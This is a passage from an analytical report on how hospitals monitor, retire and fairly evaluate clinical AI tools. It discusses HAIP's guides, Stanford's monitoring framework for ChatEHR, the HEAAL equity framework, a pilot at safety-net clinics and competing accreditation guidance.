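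If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the new version will rate such patients as lower risk. It may stop flagging them, and they would then lose the phone calls that were keeping them at home. To avoid this, the hospital would at least need to record who received a call and account for the calls in its analysis.

Interviewees would consider decommissioning a model that performed poorly, raised safety concerns, had no clinical value, lost its funding or had a better replacement. They thought the hospital should act urgently on a serious safety problem, even with little notice. Other cases were harder, especially when nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring. One operations employee described decommissioning as "really, really hard."

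One of the few real examples of retirement was software that hospitals built to manage capacity at the peak of the pandemic and withdrew because it was no longer useful. That was probably about as easy as a withdrawal gets, since the emergency had passed. A hospital can learn little from it about removing a sepsis alert that some nurses rely on and others ignore. The interviewees' other advice on this stage is sensible but untested.

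### Stanford's monitoring framework

Stanford Health Care has turned much of this into routine work. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework in active use there, which tracks three things:

- system integrity: whether the software is running without errors, and whether changes to other IT systems have disrupted it
- performance: whether the system remains accurate as care and data change
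- impact: whether clinicians and patients still benefit

Stanford's integrity and performance categories together roughly match HAIP's technical monitoring, and its impact category matches HAIP's outcome monitoring. Separating integrity from performance is useful because a broken data feed needs an engineer, whereas drift needs data scientists and clinicians. Stanford tracks usage but has no separate category for operational monitoring, so HAIP's approach gives more prominence to staff turnover.

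The main practical addition is a monitoring plan for each system. The plan lists what to measure, when to review it, and who must do what if the measures change. For the invented sepsis model, it might require a named data scientist to check the data feed within a week, and the clinical lead to decide whether to pause the alerts, if a monthly review finds that fewer than 20% of alerts are correct. Writing this down before launch, when nobody is defending the product yet, settles two of the interviewees' complaints, unclear ownership and the difficulty of stopping a system.

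### Monitoring AI that writes text

A hospital can check a sepsis model's score against what happened to the patient, but the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that generates text, may have no single right answer for comparison. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford handles this in ChatEHR, its in-house system for using LLMs with patient records. ChatEHR has seven "automations", which each perform a fixed task, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. It also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record.

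| What Stanford monitors | Fixed tasks | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Failed jobs, delays, and whether newly extracted data match the original test data | Response times, errors, number of users and types of data used |
| Performance | Results on test cases with answers approved by clinicians; clinicians' agreement with the output | Most common tasks, errors reported by users, and unsupported claims in summaries |
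| Impact | Follow-up care, staff time, use of the output and running cost | Estimated time saved and running cost |

For a fixed task, the older approach mostly still works, as long as the hospital keeps its own test cases. It needs them because an outside company can change or withdraw the product's underlying model, whatever the hospital decided at point 8. Stanford reruns its own test cases whenever an LLM changes or its supplier retires it.

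The hospice automation shows why performance and impact need separate measures. Clinicians agreed with 81% of its suggestions, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred for inpatient hospice care, or about 16 referrals per 100 suggestions reviewed. Some of the gap may be harmless, because clinicians could also agree with a suggestion if the patient might become suitable later. Stanford had no performance figures for other automations because it had launched them before it collected clinicians' feedback consistently.

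Open chat is harder, because no set of test cases can cover every question, so Stanford sorts the logs to find out what people ask for. Summaries were the most common medical task, at about 30% of queries, so the team checks a sample of them. Software splits each summary into short passages and finds the most similar passages in the patient's record, and a second LLM checks whether the record supports each statement.

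Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary in 719 summaries from the first three months. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. These figures depend on how accurately the second LLM identifies unsupported claims. The method also checks only what a summary includes, so a summary that left out a dangerous allergy could get a perfect result.

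User feedback doesn't fill that gap, because only about 5% of users rated any responses and a clinician who hasn't read the full record may not notice an omission. Shah and colleagues also worry that people will check AI-written text less as they get used to it, which is another example of automation bias. They recommend tracking how often users open the source documents, and they plan to add citations that link each fact to its place in the record.

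UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes an initial set of feasible measures that UCSF Health piloted on its AI scribe. They cover priorities such as safety, equity and effects on workflow. IHI considers best practice for generative AI to be unsettled.

Stanford's approach requires considerable resources. Its data science team works inside the IT department and includes engineers, product managers and people with clinical experience, with help from faculty and students. ChatEHR took about a year and a half to develop. LLM fees for the chat window are about $1,500 a month, excluding staff costs. The team estimates that ChatEHR will save $6 million in its first year. For the chat window, the team assumed that each query saves ten minutes and did not try to measure the benefit to patients.

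Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a challenge for health systems with limited resources. IHI suggests a more modest minimum of a fixed review schedule, a list of measures to report, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. A small hospital could write such a plan in an afternoon, but it would still need someone who can interpret the results.

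## Who uses the guides and what has been built on them

There is more evidence that hospitals belong to HAIP than that their staff read the guides. There is less evidence that staff who read the guides follow them, and less still that following them closely improves care.

### Membership, reading, practice and care

Membership in HAIP's network, which has grown since its launch, is the easiest evidence of use to document. It is weak evidence, though, because joining is free and some members had run AI programs for years before the guides existed.

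Readership is harder to judge. HAIP has many ways to reach readers, including a monthly webinar series for safety-net providers that it runs with the Center for Care Innovations and two other groups. But neither Gulamali and colleagues nor Balu and Hasan say how many people visit the guides or how many hospitals follow them. Both were arguing for expanding HAIP's work, so they had good reason to include such figures if they were impressive.

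The evidence that anyone follows the guides is mainly testimonials. Balu and Hasan quote one unnamed participant who said HAIP's resources had helped build a framework for evaluating AI. Another reported better governance of data and decision support, and added, "Our team has more confidence too." HAIP chose the quotes, and none mentions a particular guide.

The founding members' practices are even less useful as evidence. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke's oversight program, for example, predates the guides and already covered 52 models when its creators described it. If Duke's practice matches the guides, that may be because the guides describe what Duke was already doing. For its second phase, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation planned surveys and interviews about adoption at other sites.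 These would be more informative, but HAIP does not appear to have published the results.

No published study appears to compare patients' outcomes at hospitals that follow the guides with outcomes elsewhere. Gulamali and colleagues report that a sepsis tool with locally adapted workflows reduced deaths in one setting and was ineffective in another. A hospital can therefore adapt its workflow carefully, as the guides advise, and see no benefit, which is a good reason to measure outcomes at each site.

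### Matching the guides to government principles

In August 2023, HAIP released tables that match parts of its guides to four outside documents:

- the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage
- the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights
- Executive Order 13960, on how federal agencies use AI
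- the World Health Organization's framework for generating evidence on AI-based medical devices

Hasan, Prizant and colleagues returned to the subject in *Aligning AI principles and healthcare delivery organization best practices* (2025), which aims to help healthcare organizations keep up with changing rules.

A cross-reference like this can save a compliance officer some time. If a hospital's board asks what the hospital is doing about NIST's "measure" function, for example, the officer could look up the matching guides instead of starting from the framework.

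The Duke Institute for Health Innovation overstates what the tables do when it says they let users ensure compliance with the principles. A table can show that a guide covers a topic, but a hospital complies by doing what the principles call for. Most of these documents don't bind hospitals. The executive order applies to federal agencies, and Gulamali and colleagues list the AI Bill of Rights as rescinded.

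The NIST framework is voluntary too, but the match to it is probably the most useful. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* reports that federal agencies and courts increasingly refer to the framework as evidence of responsible use. For binding duties, Gulamali and colleagues point to Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which makes organizations that use AI legally responsible for managing the risk of discrimination, and to a California law that requires disclosure when generative AI writes to patients.

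### HEAAL, a framework for health equity

The people interviewed for the 2023 study, including 13 experts on ethics and bias, could not agree on how to tell whether an AI product would widen gaps in health between groups of patients. To address this, HAIP created Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), a set of step-by-step procedures that a hospital works through for each product.

HAIP started with a workshop on February 15, 2023. Sendak and colleagues report that 77 people from ten healthcare organizations and four partners discussed two models built by member organizations. One, from NewYork-Presbyterian, predicted postpartum depression, and the other, from the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, sorted patients into groups to help plan services. HAIP kept out regulators, journalists and vendors so that people could speak freely. Only 30 of the 77 participants answered a survey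 afterward, and they rated how safe they felt sharing their experiences at an average of 4.63 out of 5.

*Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes how six developers, among them a clinician, a lawyer and a community representative, turned the ideas into a draft. Duke data scientists then tried the draft on Duke's pediatric sepsis model. They repeated similar analyses because the draft grouped its procedures by topic, so they suggested organizing them by HAIP's eight decision points instead. They also wanted firmer instructions, such as whose approval to seek rather than whom to "engage." A Duke team tested the revised draft on the same model and found that using it took substantial effort but was manageable.

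The finished framework covers five domains:

- accountability: who is responsible for the product and for acting on problems
- fairness: whether the product and the care around it treat groups of patients impartially
- fitness for purpose: whether the product suits the problem, or a simpler rule would do
- reliability and validity: whether results are consistent and accurate
- transparency: whether users and patients can learn how the product works and what its risks are

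The developers dropped a sixth domain, policy and regulation, because no single set of procedures could cover every use and every state.

In an invented example, a hospital is considering a model that looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The hospital is worried about patients who need an interpreter. The table shows what it might do at each point in the assessment, along with the number of procedures that Kim and Sendak's *Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* lists for existing products and for those a hospital develops itself.

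| Key decision point | Existing product | New product | What the invented hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem | 2 | 2 | Reads research on who goes undiagnosed; asks clinicians and patients why |
| 2. Requirements | 13 | 5 | Looks for the same gap in its own records; tests an existing model on past data |
| 3. Measures | 2 | 2 | Aims to halve the gap in late diagnoses; records why it chose its fairness measure |
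| 4. Workflow | 4 | 4 | Plans follow-up calls with clinicians and with patients who need interpreters |
| 5. Evaluation | 6 | 11 | Compares the model's results for the two groups on past and live data |
| 6. Rollout | 4 | 4 | Explains the gap and the model's limits to staff and patients |
| 7. Monitoring | 3 | 3 | Tracks whether the gap in late diagnoses is shrinking |
| 8. Update or retire | 3 | 3 | Changes or withdraws the model if it is not |
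| Total | 37 | 34 | |

The hospital could easily go wrong on the fifth point. Suppose the model flags 100 English speakers and 100 patients who need an interpreter. According to past records, 60 of the English speakers have the disease but only 30 of the other group do, so the model looks twice as accurate for English speakers. The hospital then tests all 200 patients and finds the disease in 60 people in each group. The model's alerts were equally accurate for both, and doctors had missed 30 of the 60 cases among patients who need an interpreter. If the hospital had rejected the model as unfair, those 30 patients might have stayed undiagnosed.

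Kim and colleagues call this "inequitable underdiagnosis." They also describe the reverse, in which records contain too many cases among disadvantaged patients. An example is behavioral emergencies on hospital wards, which can lead staff to use restraints. The distinction between a fair algorithm and a fair result is probably HEAAL's most valuable idea, but a team eager to launch could abuse it by blaming underdiagnosis for any bad result. Past records would look the same if the model really were worse for patients who need interpreters, so the hospital has to test at least a sample of the flagged patients to find out which explanation is right.

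A model that passes every fairness test can still do harm. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which staff would have used predictions of missed appointments to double-book the time slots of the patients most likely to be absent. If both patients in a slot turn up, someone waits longer or gets a rushed visit, and the patients most likely to miss appointments are often those without a car or paid time off.

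Kim and colleagues call HEAAL "valid, thorough, and user-friendly," but the testing supports "thorough" better than "valid." Both trials used one model, at the institution that led the work, and neither measured whether the framework reduced inequity. All three models involved in its development were built in-house, although hospitals buy most of their AI. Teams at NewYork-Presbyterian and Parkland planned to apply the finished version to their own models, also built in-house, and publish the results.

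### The Practice Network

HAIP has tested its advice most directly through the Practice Network, a free 12-month program that began in August 2024. Four of its five sites are federally qualified health centers, clinics that receive federal support to treat underserved patients. The fifth is a community hospital. Each site chose its own product.

| Site | AI product | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Health center, San Diego, California | Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | FDA-approved device |
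| Health center, Flagstaff, Arizona | Scribe | Generative AI |
| Health center, Cleveland, Texas | Scribe | Generative AI |
| Health center, Minneapolis, Minnesota | Prediction of missed appointments | From Epic, a health-record vendor |
| Community hospital, Raleigh, North Carolina | Sepsis prediction | From Epic |

HAIP assigned mentors to the sites and gave each a project plan with milestones at the eight decision points. Sites could also use a shared library of templates and book office hours with specialists in regulation, liability, vendor contracts, community engagement and data governance. One set of office hours covered Epic's support for its AI tools and Seismometer, its free software for evaluating models. Gulamali and colleagues' paper also lists Epic among its author affiliations, so HAIP now works more closely with at least one vendor than it did when it wrote the guides. This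 closer relationship is useful to a clinic with an Epic product, but the clinic should also get advice from someone who doesn't work with Epic.

This is a better test than HEAAL's because outside companies developed all five products. The Minneapolis project also raises the double-booking problem directly. The same prediction that could lead a clinic to double-book could instead prompt a reminder call or a ride to the clinic, which would help the patient. Balu and Hasan do not say which use the center chose.

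Gulamali and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a rigorous independent evaluation was in progress but no findings were available yet, and none appear to have come out since. Even good results would leave some doubt about how much the guides themselves helped, because the sites also received mentors, specialists and peer support. To separate the effect of the guides from that of the added support, HAIP would need to compare the sites with similar clinics that had only the web pages. If a later round attracted more applicants than it had places, HAIP could choose among them by lottery and follow both those it accepted and those it turned away.

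### Do the guides fit AI scribes?

HAIP finished its interviews only two months after ChatGPT's release, but the two scribe projects show that much of its advice still applies. A clinic that wants a scribe still has to decide whether paperwork is its most urgent problem, question the vendor, find the money, train clinicians and make someone responsible for the product.

The technical advice at points 3 and 5 fits AI scribes less well. As with Stanford's AI-written summaries, a clinic has to check a scribe's notes for unsupported claims and omissions instead of calculating sensitivity.

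A silent trial is also awkward because a scribe has to listen to the visit, so the clinic has to think about telling patients and obtaining consent. Balu and Hasan list patient disclosure tools among the things sites still need. The clinic could have doctors write their own notes for a few dozen visits and compare them with the scribe's drafts. This would find errors but temporarily add to the work the scribe is supposed to reduce.

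Gulamali and colleagues describe the research on scribes' return on investment as mixed across settings. OCHIN (2026), whose members include many safety-net clinics, helps its members use an Epic dashboard to compare time spent on notes and after-hours charting before and after adoption, which is practical for clinics without their own analysts.

Time savings can be misleading, though. Suppose a doctor spends six minutes writing a note, and a scribe cuts this to two minutes of light editing. Over 20 visits, the doctor saves 80 minutes. If checking each draft properly takes another three minutes, the saving is only 20 minutes. A doctor who skips the check will therefore look more successful on a dashboard, so a clinic should review a sample of notes for errors as well as the time saved.

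Patient outcomes get less attention. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, an evaluation with 20 doctors at seven clinics, focused on whether clinicians accepted the tool and could fit it into their work. These are reasonable questions to start with, but doctors can be satisfied with a scribe that makes mistakes.

HEAAL has a similar gap, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated it for generative AI. Its central question still applies to scribes. A clinic could compare error rates in notes from visits in different languages, or with patients who have different accents. The eight decisions also apply well to scribes, but a clinic would have to replace most of the interviewees' methods for measuring and testing a model.

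### Can a small clinic do all this?

The most obvious objection to HAIP's approach is that it takes a lot of work. HEAAL alone has 37 procedures for an existing product and involves eight kinds of participants, from senior leaders to patients. Sendak and colleagues concede that most healthcare organizations could be unable to make the investment it requires. Hussein and colleagues put HEAAL among the most comprehensive of the 29 documents they analyzed, but found that such frameworks tend to suit large academic systems.

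Small sites can't easily solve this by hiring. Mark Sendak told Healthcare Dive that many safety-net providers have no data scientists, and that employing them may not make sense for some because they are expensive and bring in no revenue from patient care. A California State Assembly document lists other obstacles, including tight budgets, unclear liability and weak IT. Balu and Hasan state on a slide that guidelines are not the same as readiness.

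HAIP's response is a hub-and-spoke network. Hubs are organizations with expertise, such as academic hospitals, law firms, universities and technology companies. Spokes are the clinics and hospitals that need help, and a coordinating center matches them with hubs. A community hospital that wanted a sepsis model, for example, could get clinical advice from a hospital that already uses one and legal advice from a law firm.

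Gulamali and colleagues base their case on earlier technology programs. In 2010, the federal government set up regional centers to help small practices adopt electronic health records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted all or part of a system, compared with 58% of other practices. The practices that signed up were probably keener to adopt the records, so the centers may not account for the whole difference. The telehealth example is weaker. The share of physicians whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25.1% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2022, but the pandemic and a change in Medicare payment would have raised it even without resource centers.

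Both examples also measure adoption, which is a poor goal for AI because a clinic that looks closely at a product and turns it down may have made the right decision. Gulamali and colleagues recognize this and want future programs to track safe and effective use instead.

A hub can review a vendor's contract once, share its questions with 50 clinics, and supply software for testing a model. But Kim and colleagues insist that each new setting needs its own HEAAL assessment, because patients, data and workflows differ. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each spoke have a project manager, a clinical champion, an executive sponsor, and people for IT and analytics. Outside organizations can fill some of these roles, but a clinic's own staff still have to change how they work.

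Cost is another limit. The pilot reached five sites with philanthropic money, while Gulamali and colleagues count about 1,500 community health centers and 6,200 hospitals in the United States. They want public funding in place before regulators require local testing, because a clinic that can't afford the tests might otherwise have to give up AI. HAIP could benefit from such funding, but the argument for providing it before requiring tests is sound. The argument leaves open what a clinic should do with a risky product in the meantime, and sometimes the right choice is not to use it.

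Sharing expertise would work better if small sites also had less to do. HEAAL applies its standard procedures to every product, so a model that predicts missed appointments goes through much the same steps as one that predicts sepsis. Hussein and colleagues propose a more flexible approach, a five-level scale called HAIRA that sets targets according to an organization's resources. A clinic could use it to decide which checks it can manage now. But a low target for a poor clinic could become a lower standard of safety for its patients, so the clinic would also need to avoid products that require more oversight than it can provide.

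### Other guidance

The main alternative comes from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a network of more than 3,000 organizations that includes technology startups as well as health systems and patient groups. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, released in September 2025, was the first formal AI framework from a US accrediting body, according to the National Law Review. It sets out seven things an organization should have in place for all its AI, such as a governance structure, privacy protections and a way to report safety problems confidentially. HAIP, by contrast, wrote its guides without vendors and organized them around decisions about a single product. RUAIH is deliberately high-level, so CHAI followed it in May 2026 with more practical playbooks, which drew on more than 150 clinicians and AI leaders, according to Healthcare Dive. Baker Donelson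 notes that the playbooks' baseline controls vary with an organization's size, which makes them a more realistic starting point for a small clinic than HEAAL. CHAI also planned separate playbooks for safety-net clinics with the national association of community health centers, Fierce Healthcare reported. All of this guidance is voluntary, like HAIP's, and so is the certification that the Joint Commission plans to base on the playbooks. Hospitals already depend on the commission for accreditation, so its advice will probably influence their boards more than HAIP's guides, which are on a free website from Duke.
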